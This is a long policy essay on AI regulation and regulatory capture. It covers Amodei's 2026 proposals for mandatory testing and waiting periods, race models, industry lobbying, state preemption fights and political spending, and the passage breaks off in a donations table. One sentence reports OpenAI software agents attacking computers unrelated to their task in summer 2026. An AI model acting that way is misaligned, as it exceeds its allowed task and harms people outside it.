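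There is some evidence that companies copy each other. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published frontier safety policies, including Meta, xAI and Nvidia. A developer had piloted the first such policy only in September 2023. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" about drastic measures like pausing development. Anthropic had made a firmer promise to pause but withdrew it. Competition for staff may spread good practices that demand little of developers, but it has not so far bound any of them to pause.

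### What Amodei wants the law to require

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei wrote that he had previously asked only for transparency because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, and detailed rules might have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. By mid-2026 he thought models' hacking abilities had made the danger clear. He compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, and proposed compulsory outside testing for models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could make those dangers worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, with safeguards against political favouritism.

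This argument is mostly about danger, and it would apply even without competition. An aircraft maker with no competitors would still have to prove that its planes were safe, because a crash can kill people who never bought anything from it. Aditya Sinha, writing in The New Indian Express, uses the same reasoning against Sacks's claim that liability already gives companies enough reason to be careful. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's software agents attacked computers unrelated to their task. The victims were not OpenAI's customers, so they could not protect themselves by choosing another supplier. Courts can make a company pay for such damage only after it happens, and Sinha argues that nobody can insure a catastrophe.

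Amodei's November essay puts more weight on competition. He argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports. He proposes five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks before they trained it or used it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
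- Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test and audit models, and the government could block their training, internal use or release.
- Every frontier company would accept embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access.
- A developer would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models. Safety work would probably be exempt.
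- A government agency would set levels of capability that a model could not exceed until its developer had met matching safety and security requirements.

Companies would remain liable for harm, and states could pass stricter laws. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also wanted outside testing before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), but they would benefit if the rules favoured leading developers.

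Support from people outside the companies is more informative. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called Amodei's essay "very good" and agreed with many of its proposals, although he doubted that Anthropic would lobby for them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation may be a good place to start, even though the group's larger plan is international. Others think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch the proposed waiting periods would let the industry get "dangerously close" to fully automated self-improvement.

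The think tank IFP is more cautious. It supports some preparation for a slowdown but warns that "pacing" could mean many different policies, and that governments should not lightly delay the benefits of better AI. The payoff table omits those benefits because it includes only the two firms' gains. A rule could raise both firms' payoffs from 1 to 3 and still delay a useful medicine for patients.

Karpf calls Amodei's plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic" and does not want the company that is winning the race to set the pace for everyone. Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, so its rivals would have more to change. But in the payoff table, a firm that is already careful gains most from a rule that binds a racing competitor, with its payoff rising from 0 to 3. The benefit to Anthropic is therefore consistent with both a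 real race and an attempt at regulatory capture.

The waiting period would be a better test of Karpf's claim than the audits. If it applied only to models well ahead of all others, the leader would wait while its rivals caught up by as much as 90 days. If it applied to every developer that reached a fixed level of capability, each follower would wait in turn and the leader would keep its place. Amodei's essay gives no specific thresholds, so it is too early to say which he is asking for.

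Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators can police a company that invites them in. He writes that bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. This is a good objection to Anthropic's voluntary arrangements, but it strengthens the case for a law, as long as someone other than the leading companies writes it.

### When self-interest is enough to stop a race

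*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when competitors would slow down without anyone forcing them. None of the seven researchers who wrote it works for an AI company, but two belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

Their model has two states, each of which either races towards superintelligence or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that costs both states C. Racing improves a state's chance of winning. A state will pause beside a pausing rival if

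C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

and it will pause even beside a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and B measures how much speed a state gains by racing. If the states are evenly matched (q = 0.5) and the winner takes everything (W = 1), the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9 when B is 1.5, the value in one of the paper's examples.

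If the harm from a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race, much as in the payoff table. If it would be more than 8.9 times that value, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those thresholds, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause too, so reliable inspection could be enough to stop the race. A smaller advantage from winning makes restraint easier, and if the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

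The result changes when one state is clearly ahead. If that state has an 88% chance of winning an equal contest and C is 2, it pauses even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway and has more to lose from a catastrophe. The laggard still races, since speed gives it its best chance of overtaking. Sinha thinks Amodei's September essay describes this situation, with China as the laggard.

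In this example, a rule that made both states pause would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.51 to 0.88 and cut the laggard's from 0.21 to 0.12. The rule would remove the 15% risk that comes with a win for the laggard and also protect the leader's position, so supporters of regulation and critics of Anthropic could both be right about it. The example also partly supports Sacks, because a leader that is far enough ahead and frightened enough has good reason to pause without a law.

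The model fits companies imperfectly. A company's shareholders cannot lose more than they invested, however much damage a catastrophe does to everyone else, so companies may race in circumstances where states would stop. Roussel and colleagues also model only one decision and two players. They expect more players to make restraint harder, and frontier AI has more than two developers. The 15% risk is their own estimate, based on surveys of researchers who disagree widely.

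### Entrants and outsiders

A rule can stop a dangerous race and still keep new companies out. Suppose complying with the rule costs 1 for each of the two firms in the payoff table. After that cost, each firm gets 2 when both are careful, more than the 1 it would get by racing without a rule. But a new company that expected to make 0.5 before paying the same cost would stay out.

Exemptions for smaller developers, like the one in SB 53, are meant to prevent this. Amodei says that the regulation Anthropic has supported applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Hot Air, 2026) disputes this, alleging that draft legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress would cover models trained with 10^25 operations. Today's frontier models use about 10^27, a hundred times as many. If the allegation is right, the draft would cover developers well behind the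 leaders.

A high threshold protects entrants, but it can also exempt the third firm that breaks the rule. Protecting entrants conflicts most with preventing dangerous models when companies are a few months behind the frontier, since they could both take the leaders' customers and build a dangerous model. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would handle these companies better than one based on company size. It would cover even a small developer if its model was risky, and exempt harmless start-ups regardless of how much computing they used. But it would rely on the tests that Westover and Sheffield distrust.

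No American threshold can bind Chinese developers. Hot Air argues that this makes pacing impossible, since Chinese companies would not adopt Amodei's rules or let Western auditors in. Amodei replies that American developers have some time to spare because they usually lead China, though rarely by more than six to twelve months. A single 90-day wait would fit within that lead. Three in a row would take about nine months, which could use up the lead. However, developers could continue other work during each wait, and Chinese companies that learn from American models would probably slow down too.

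## The case that the industry mostly uses its influence to weaken rules

The dispute between Amodei's critics and defenders concerns a company that asks for regulation, but many academics who study AI policy worry more about companies that use their influence to weaken or prevent rules. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who co-edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, has used the term "corrosive capture" for influence that weakens regulation. On this view, weak rules hurt the public and help the leading developers, which already have the customers, data and money that entrants lack.

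### What policy experts feared in 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly in the United States, conducted in January and February 2024. It defines capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition covers cases where a company guts a safety bill, as well as the protection of incumbents described in Stigler's theory.

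Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it mattered much. One said regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. The other said developers were not yet seeking such barriers because they had not managed to commercialise their products. The second reason no longer holds, as Anthropic's revenue shows. The first still applies to a firm that wants to train a frontier model, but not to the followers that spend less on training, which critics say Anthropic wants to stop.

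Wei and colleagues also showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel | How it works | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies put their case to officials directly, often in private | 13 |
| Academic capture | Company money and computing steer university research | 10 |
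| Information management | Companies withhold facts about their systems or release only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to executives' expertise or fame | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence news coverage, for example through sponsored articles | 7 |

These figures show how many experts thought a channel important and do not measure how much any company changed a law. The sample was not random and excluded people who worked for developers of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts did not believe that industry had already captured American AI policy.

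The interviewees also disagreed about what good policy would look like. Between them they named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in more than half of the interviews. People with different goals for regulation can disagree about whether industry has weakened a particular law.

### How companies set the agenda

Wei and colleagues heard in one interview that companies regularly told officials to avoid regulation so that the United States could win an AI arms race with China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that governments can become secure by removing safety oversight to lead in AI, and argues that AI's security risks call for stronger regulation. Amodei also reasons from competition, but he concludes that rules should bind all the competitors. The China argument is strongest against a rule that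 binds only American firms and slows them substantially, and it has little force against one that requires a few days of paperwork.

Companies can also draw officials into technical detail. A former congressional staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics, which outsiders can't match or check.

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that a company's own safety work can also help to set the agenda. Their main example is evaluation, the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Companies present these tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary policies, under which they promise extra safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of capability. But when governments consider binding rules, the companies describe the science of testing as young, as OpenAI did in 2023. Amodei gave the same reason for not legislating "too prescriptively,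 too early" in commenting on SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law in California, in 2024. Governments and universities then work on improving the tests, often with industry money, while the voluntary policies stay in place.

The companies' two positions are easier to reconcile than Yew and Judge suggest. A test can be good enough for a company that can revise it next month but too crude for a statute that might last ten years. The argument would look like a delaying tactic if a company kept making it however good the tests became. Anthropic stopped making it in June 2026, when Amodei asked for compulsory outside testing. This counts against the delaying-tactic theory in Anthropic's case, although he asked about two years after urging California to hold back.

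Yew and Judge also describe technologies that help a company avoid existing laws. A developer that trains on synthetic data, which is generated by another AI system, can argue that it does not need consent from the people whose work or personal details were in the original data. Adobe, for instance, advertised its Firefly image generator as designed not to infringe copyright, but up to 14% of Firefly's training data may have come from Midjourney, a rival generator that was trained on real images.

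Yew and Judge do not claim that such technologies fail to protect people. Encryption keeps messages private and also spares a company from having to answer government demands for their contents, and a company might adopt it for either reason. The paper gives examples of how safety and privacy work could reduce regulation, but does not measure how often legislators backed down as a result.

Even a clear change in policy can be hard to attribute to industry influence. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes an aggressive campaign against AI regulation and a "total reversal" in Washington's position. Companies may have helped bring this about, but the United States also elected a new president in 2024, and an administration that dislikes regulation can change policy without being lobbied.

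### Who gives officials their evidence

Thomas Metcalf, in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), warns that powerful organisations could use AI safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. That is closer to David Sacks's complaint than to the fear of weak rules. But according to Dickinson's summary, Metcalf is worried about fast innovation, concentrated resources and officials who know less than the companies do, and a company could exploit these conditions just as well to weaken a rule as to obtain one.

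One version of this worry is that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information that nobody else can match. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in public comments, the written responses anyone can send when an American agency proposes a rule or asks for information. They used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests concerning AI.

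Researchers found that businesses cited less evidence than most other organisations. In comments of the same length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, and universities cited 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

Businesses did not stand out for citing their own work, although Tran and colleagues had expected them to. Thirty-eight organisations, including 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities, made 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work. The researchers conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

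However, citations are an imperfect measure of what a company can tell a regulator. A developer's most valuable knowledge about its models may be unpublished, and it can describe that knowledge without citing anyone. The researchers also excluded reports attached to the comments. In addition, trade associations speak for businesses, and they cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' own rate.

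The study did not test whether agencies followed the advice they received. Earlier research on American rulemaking, which Tran and colleagues review, is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and her colleagues found that well-funded commenters, especially businesses, had a disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. If businesses do have more influence over AI rules while citing less published evidence, that influence must come from something else.

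### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to catalogue the industry's methods more fully in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from bribery to sponsoring conferences, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They took 25 at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 came from Reuters and covered the periods around the EU's negotiations on its AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France between 2023 and 2025.

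They counted 249 instances. The most common types were attempts to influence public debate and what they call "elusion of law", which includes breaking or misreading existing laws on copyright, privacy, competition and labour. They also recorded the accompanying arguments. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16% of the articles, and complaints about red tape in 15%.

Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' forum but in only 3% of those from Reuters. Neither figure is a good measure of lobbying across the industry. The forum articles came from a collection chosen because it concerned regulation and capture, while the Reuters figure is limited by how much lobbying happens in private and goes unreported.

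Two members of the team read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled their differences by discussion. Some differences were oversights, but others came from uncertainty about what counted. For example, one reader classed a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of the German government, and the other did not. They eventually dropped the label.

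Birhane and colleagues state that their study does not measure the extent of capture or its effect on regulation, but they still conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency. That conclusion needs evidence about what happened to the rules, which a count of reported tactics does not provide.

The count also cannot show whether companies mostly weaken rules, because it treats lobbying as a mechanism of capture whether the company wants a stricter law or a looser one. It also includes both complaints about unfair rules ("playing victim") and companies' claims to be guardians of safety when they do nothing meaningful about it ("ethics washing"). The readers found no capture in 11 of the Reuters articles, so the method can give a negative result for a particular article, but no pattern of lobbying for or against regulation could contradict the broader theory. The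 arguments about innovation and red tape are more informative because they clearly favour less regulation. However, the readers were recording arguments that served capture and might have passed over a company's arguments for a stronger law.

Researchers would learn more by applying Carpenter and Moss's test to successive drafts of a law. They could record which companies asked for each change and whether it strengthened or weakened the provisions the public needed. For example, one expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said companies had tried to widen the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models and raise its compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. If developers had more often asked for lower thresholds and narrower exemptions, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

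### Who gains when rules are weak

Weak rules can benefit the whole industry without helping its leaders against their rivals. Suppose AI products cause harm worth 1% of sales, and no court makes the sellers pay for it. Anthropic would avoid costs of about $680 million a year at its third-quarter rate of revenue, and a start-up with sales of $20 million would avoid $200,000. Each saves the same share of its revenue, so neither gains on the other. But a company that pays to prevent harm is at a disadvantage against competitors that do not.

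Incumbents benefit more directly from not having to share data or make their products work with competitors'. For example, a customer that could save $50,000 a year by moving to an entrant's model, but had to spend $150,000 on transferring its data and rebuilding its software, would need three years to recover the cost. If a law required suppliers to make data portable and use common interfaces, the move might cost $25,000 and pay for itself in six months. Birhane and colleagues found that the industry opposed interoperability rules by citing privacy and data security. Moving data between companies does create risks, but rejecting the rules for that reason also makes it harder for customers to leave. The advantage to incumbents is smaller where switching is already easy, as it seems to be for Vercel's customers.

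Incumbents can also gain if nobody reviews their acquisitions. Suppose a leading company makes $500 million a year in profit without a serious competitor, but would make only $150 million if an entrant forced it to cut prices, and the entrant would make the same. The entrant is then worth $150 million a year to its owners but $350 million a year to the leader, because buying it would prevent that loss of profit. Both companies' owners benefit from a sale at any price in between, and customers lose the lower prices. An exclusive deal for chips or distribution could keep the entrant out without a purchase.

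Competition law already covers many such deals, so lax enforcement is a greater danger here than a missing statute. One expert told Wei and colleagues that technology companies had sometimes broken rules for ten years because enforcers did not understand what was happening, and gave the example of Facebook letting advertisers target housing advertisements by race.

A law can also be weaker for some companies than for others. Some of the experts feared that companies would shift legal duties from model developers to deployers, the businesses that use the models in their own products. This would favour Anthropic and OpenAI over many of the start-ups that buy from them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model of developers and the specialist firms that adapt their technology to show how weak regulation can reduce safety.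 For instance, a developer might do less safety work if the law made its customers responsible for the result, even though the developer understood the AI model much better.

Entrants sometimes lobby for weak rules too. Cédric O, a former French minister who had joined Mistral, then a new company, lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company. Yew and Judge report that Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the Act, and that the final law exempted much of it. That exemption could help small open-weight developers compete with Google. Weak rules therefore favour the leaders only when stronger rules would have fallen mainly on them or made it easier for their customers to switch to competitors.

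A former congressional staffer described a kind of rule that requires only what a large company already does. Such a rule fits both theories of capture. If the company's practices were inadequate, the rule would protect the public poorly and still burden new entrants.

### Accusing other people of capture

An accusation of capture can itself be a way to influence policy. In what some writers call "reverse regulatory capture", a company or official opposes a rule by claiming that another company wrote it for its own benefit. The accusation appeals most to people who distrust big companies, many of whom would otherwise support regulation. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these accusations in AI, including statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Yann LeCun (then Meta's chief AI scientist) and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. They also cite Adler (2021),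 which describes how talk of regulatory capture helped to legitimise the deregulation of Boston's ride-for-hire industry.

Officials can use the accusation too. When Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, he worked for an administration that wanted to stop states from regulating AI. By presenting state laws as Anthropic's project, he could attack them without discussing what they required.

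An official might also want to protect an industry that AI threatens. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many established groups, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. If a regulator banned a cheap AI legal service to protect lawyers' incomes, it could dismiss the developer's objections as an attempt at regulatory capture.

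Andreessen Horowitz would profit from lighter rules for start-ups, but it could still be right that a particular licensing law would protect OpenAI from competition. That claim needs evidence as strong as OpenAI would need to show that the law would save lives.

People with very different politics can make the accusation because they have different ideas of the public interest. The R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists of Yandle's theory and discusses their warnings under the heading "AI Technopanics". In *AI Policy for Whom?*, Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025) argue for an openly anti-capitalist AI policy with democratic control of the technology's infrastructure. R Street would probably see a strict licensing law as favouring large companies, and Ericson and colleagues might see a mild disclosure law the same way. Wei and colleagues warn that declaring a policy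 captured while legislators are still debating it can be confusing or counterproductive.

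## Whether companies' policy positions follow their commercial interests

If AI companies ask only for rules that suit them, anyone who knows a company's market position should be able to predict what it will lobby for. The prediction has to come before the lobbying, because almost any request can look selfish in hindsight.

OpenAI and Anthropic lead the market and sell access to closed models. If companies' policy positions follow their commercial interests, these two should want one set of national rules that they can easily afford to follow, few limits on their own releases, and firm limits on the developers close behind them. Google should want much the same, but should be warier of a new regulator that might also look into its search and advertising businesses. Meta has published the weights of many models, so it should oppose any rule that makes developers responsible for what other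 people do with them. xAI trails the leaders, so it should want rules that slow them down without restricting xAI.

If policy positions follow commercial interests, Microsoft should favour rules that suit big, inspected data centres, because it has a large stake in OpenAI and rents out computing. Nvidia should oppose anything that reduces demand for chips. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz should want few rules for start-ups, although its holding in OpenAI gives it some reason to protect a leading developer. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells models to businesses and does not compete at the frontier, should worry most about fixed costs.

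The table compares these predictions with the companies' positions on three issues: the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with its AI Act, California's failed safety bill SB 1047, and preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. A dash means the company took no prominent public position.

| Actor | EU code (2025) | SB 1047 (2024) | Preemption | Does the prediction hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
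| OpenAI | Signed | Opposed | For | Partly |
| Anthropic | Signed | Sought amendments, then gave qualified support | Against, unless the federal law is strong | Partly |
| Google | Signed, with reservations | Opposed | For | Mostly |
| Meta | Refused | Opposed | For | Yes |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Elon Musk supported it | – | No |
| Microsoft | Signed | – | For | Mostly |
| Nvidia | – | – | For | Yes |
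| Andreessen Horowitz | – | Opposed | For | Yes |
| Cohere | Signed | – | – | No |

Commercial interest predicts the firms that dislike rules quite well. It does worse with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose requests have changed over time.

### OpenAI's request for a licensing agency

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards", as Cheddar reported. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) limited the proposal to models above a certain level of capability. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also backed licences later that month. Google preferred to leave AI to existing agencies.

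These positions match the predictions closely. Licensing would have suited OpenAI especially well, because in 2023 it was well ahead of everyone else.

In Europe, however, OpenAI lobbied to weaken the AI Act while calling in public for stronger guardrails, as Perrigo (2023) showed from official documents in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. The company had argued in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. A company that feared only much more powerful models could honestly hold both views. But both positions also served OpenAI's commercial interests, because the licence would have applied mainly to future models, while the AI Act threatened products it was already selling.

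In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that the United States needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", a change in tone that Fortune (2025) contrasted with his testimony two years earlier. The simplest version of the capture theory predicts the opposite change, because cheap open-weight models were much closer to OpenAI's in 2025 than in 2023, and a licensing system that delayed them would have been worth more to OpenAI.

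Politics explains the change better. KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* reports that President Trump had repealed his predecessor's order on AI risks on the first day of his second term. After that, a request for a licensing agency would have failed. Companies may ask for whatever the current government is likely to give them, which makes their public statements poor evidence of what they believe.

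### The state laws of 2024 and 2025

California's SB 1047 would have made developers write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train and keep the ability to shut those models down. It would also have let the state sue over serious harm. Meta opposed the bill. So did OpenAI and Google, even though the shutdown requirement could have helped protect them from open-weight competitors. OpenAI argued that such risks were a federal matter and that the bill would drive companies out of the state.

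Andreessen Horowitz also campaigned against the bill, although it exempted nearly all the start-ups the firm invests in. The firm still had an interest in the result, because many start-ups build on open models that Meta and others might have stopped publishing if the bill had become law.

In July 2024, Anthropic asked California legislators to amend SB 1047, an AI safety bill, by dropping a proposed new agency and preventing the state from punishing developers before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Elon Musk supported the bill more clearly, although it would have covered his own company, xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

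California tried again in 2025 with the lighter SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed before it passed but OpenAI did not. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European arrangements as complying with state law. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed it as "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", according to a letter by the California congresswoman Doris Matsui (2025). A year later OpenAI listed SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws it had "supported", which overstates its part in SB 53.

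OpenAI still had a good deal of influence over both laws. Bordelon (2026), in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, reports that the laws "largely reflect the company's preferred policies" after substantial input from its lobbyists. They require developers to disclose information but add little liability. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Bordelon that these states were going to regulate AI anyway and that the only question was how. He wanted large states to copy one another until they had created a national standard, a plan he called "reverse federalism".

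Lehane modelled the plan on the technology industry's work on data privacy, where lobbyists obtained nearly identical laws in many states. Privacy campaigners saw those laws as gifts to the industry, mainly because they stopped people from suing. In 2025 OpenAI also subpoenaed an opponent, Nathan Calvin of the safety group Encode AI, over his work on California's AI safety legislation.

The theory that companies weaken rules fits this record better than the theory that they seek protection. A company that wanted a barrier against start-ups would not have needed to keep penalties low.

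### Who wants to override state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. OpenAI and Google had asked the White House that March to override state AI laws, and the *Financial Times* reported in June that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were pressing senators to pass the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

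In December 2025 President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Two months later his administration told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican AI safety bill, and the bill then failed. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) also reports that the bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a state senator with 69.5% of the vote.

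The industry's main argument for preemption is that many different laws are expensive to follow. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which CCIA largely assumed.

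CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, also says that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If he is right, the large companies lobbying for preemption are trying to remove a barrier that protects them from new competitors. However, his argument applies much better to state laws on chatbots or hiring software, which can affect small firms, than to frontier safety laws such as SB 53, which exempt them. Overriding SB 53 would therefore save money almost exclusively for the largest developers.

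State politicians have an interest too, since preemption would take away their powers. In June 2026, 203 of them from 42 states opposed a three-year freeze proposed in the House. They warned that the industry would use the freeze to get state laws struck down in court.

### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

OpenAI's position shifted again in June 2026, when it published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, which asked for national rules that built on the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan described preemption in far more detail than the tests and thresholds needed to make the rules work. OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a model's release, whereas Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, would have let the government do so.

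In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July, Lehane (2026) warned states against "policy creep" and told them to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. But eight weeks later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (9 September), Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, and urged states to "raise the bar" until Congress acted. He also wanted shared standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. He endorsed four Californian bills, and said OpenAI had changed its mind about some of them because of the recent jump in capabilities.

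Some of the four bills would put little burden on OpenAI. AB 1864 would regulate companies that make synthetic DNA. SB 813 and AB 1405 would regulate the organisations that assess and audit AI, although they could make audits of OpenAI more demanding. Only SB 1119, which would require age checks, audits and parental controls for children's use of companion chatbots, would directly restrict the kind of product OpenAI sells. The legislature had already passed all four bills, but the endorsements could still matter because Newsom could have vetoed them, as he had vetoed SB 1047.

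Lehane also tried to pre-empt the charge of regulatory capture. He wrote that the national rules should cover only a handful of rich laboratories, leave start-ups alone, and not become "open-weights policy by another name". Such a law would bind Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI, but would do little to delay the cheaper developers behind them.

### How the companies reacted to the bills of late 2026

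Congress gave the companies several chances to move from general support to backing particular wording. Senators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable precautions and could send in government auditors. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the same measure would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Gold and Wu (2026) found in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of these talks. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical and said the talks might leave the industry policing itself.

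In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed the FRONTIER Act, which combined disclosure, audits and incident reporting with preemption of state law in those areas. Lehane had called many provisions of their earlier, broader draft "thoughtful and worthy of support", and the trade group TechNet called that draft "a constructive starting point". Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits. The serious disagreements were about who could stop a model and what would happen to state law.

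Anthropic's position on those two questions became clearer in October, when *Politico* reported that the company had privately circulated a draft bill. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model was foreseeably about to cause over $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other agency could suspend a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* also reports that the draft would override certain state laws. Anthropic had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate".

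Whether the draft contradicts that statement depends on whether it is a strong law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that no incident that leading laboratories had disclosed by early November had caused harm on the scale of the draft's threshold.

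The limit on other agencies looks especially self-interested. In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and the draft would make another such suspension harder. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered that the draft left national security powers and export controls in place. He said a power to halt models needed protection against abuse, and that Anthropic would revise the wording to leave more to the states. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought Anthropic was putting its business first and replied that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model before arguing the case in court.

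A government that can halt a company's products without going to court can also use that threat to punish a company it dislikes. But a company that expects AI to become catastrophically dangerous has proposed a slower process for halting products in an emergency than many of its allies want.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan announced a version of the FRONTIER Act in November that would override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte had not agreed to it by the end of the month. This version separates the desire for uniform rules from the desire for stronger safety rules, which are usually hard to tell apart. California could still go further than the federal minimum, so a company that mainly wants uniform rules would gain little, while one that mainly wants stronger safety rules would lose nothing. Democrats will control both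 houses of Congress from January 2027, so OpenAI and Anthropic may soon have to choose between these aims.

### Where the political money went

The companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 US midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums. Developers and a few individuals gave more than $180 million to super PACs and related nonprofits, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

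| Group | What it wants | Main known donors | 2026 spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One light national standard | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, $25 million; $100 million tied to a venture firm with a large OpenAI stake | At least $54 million |
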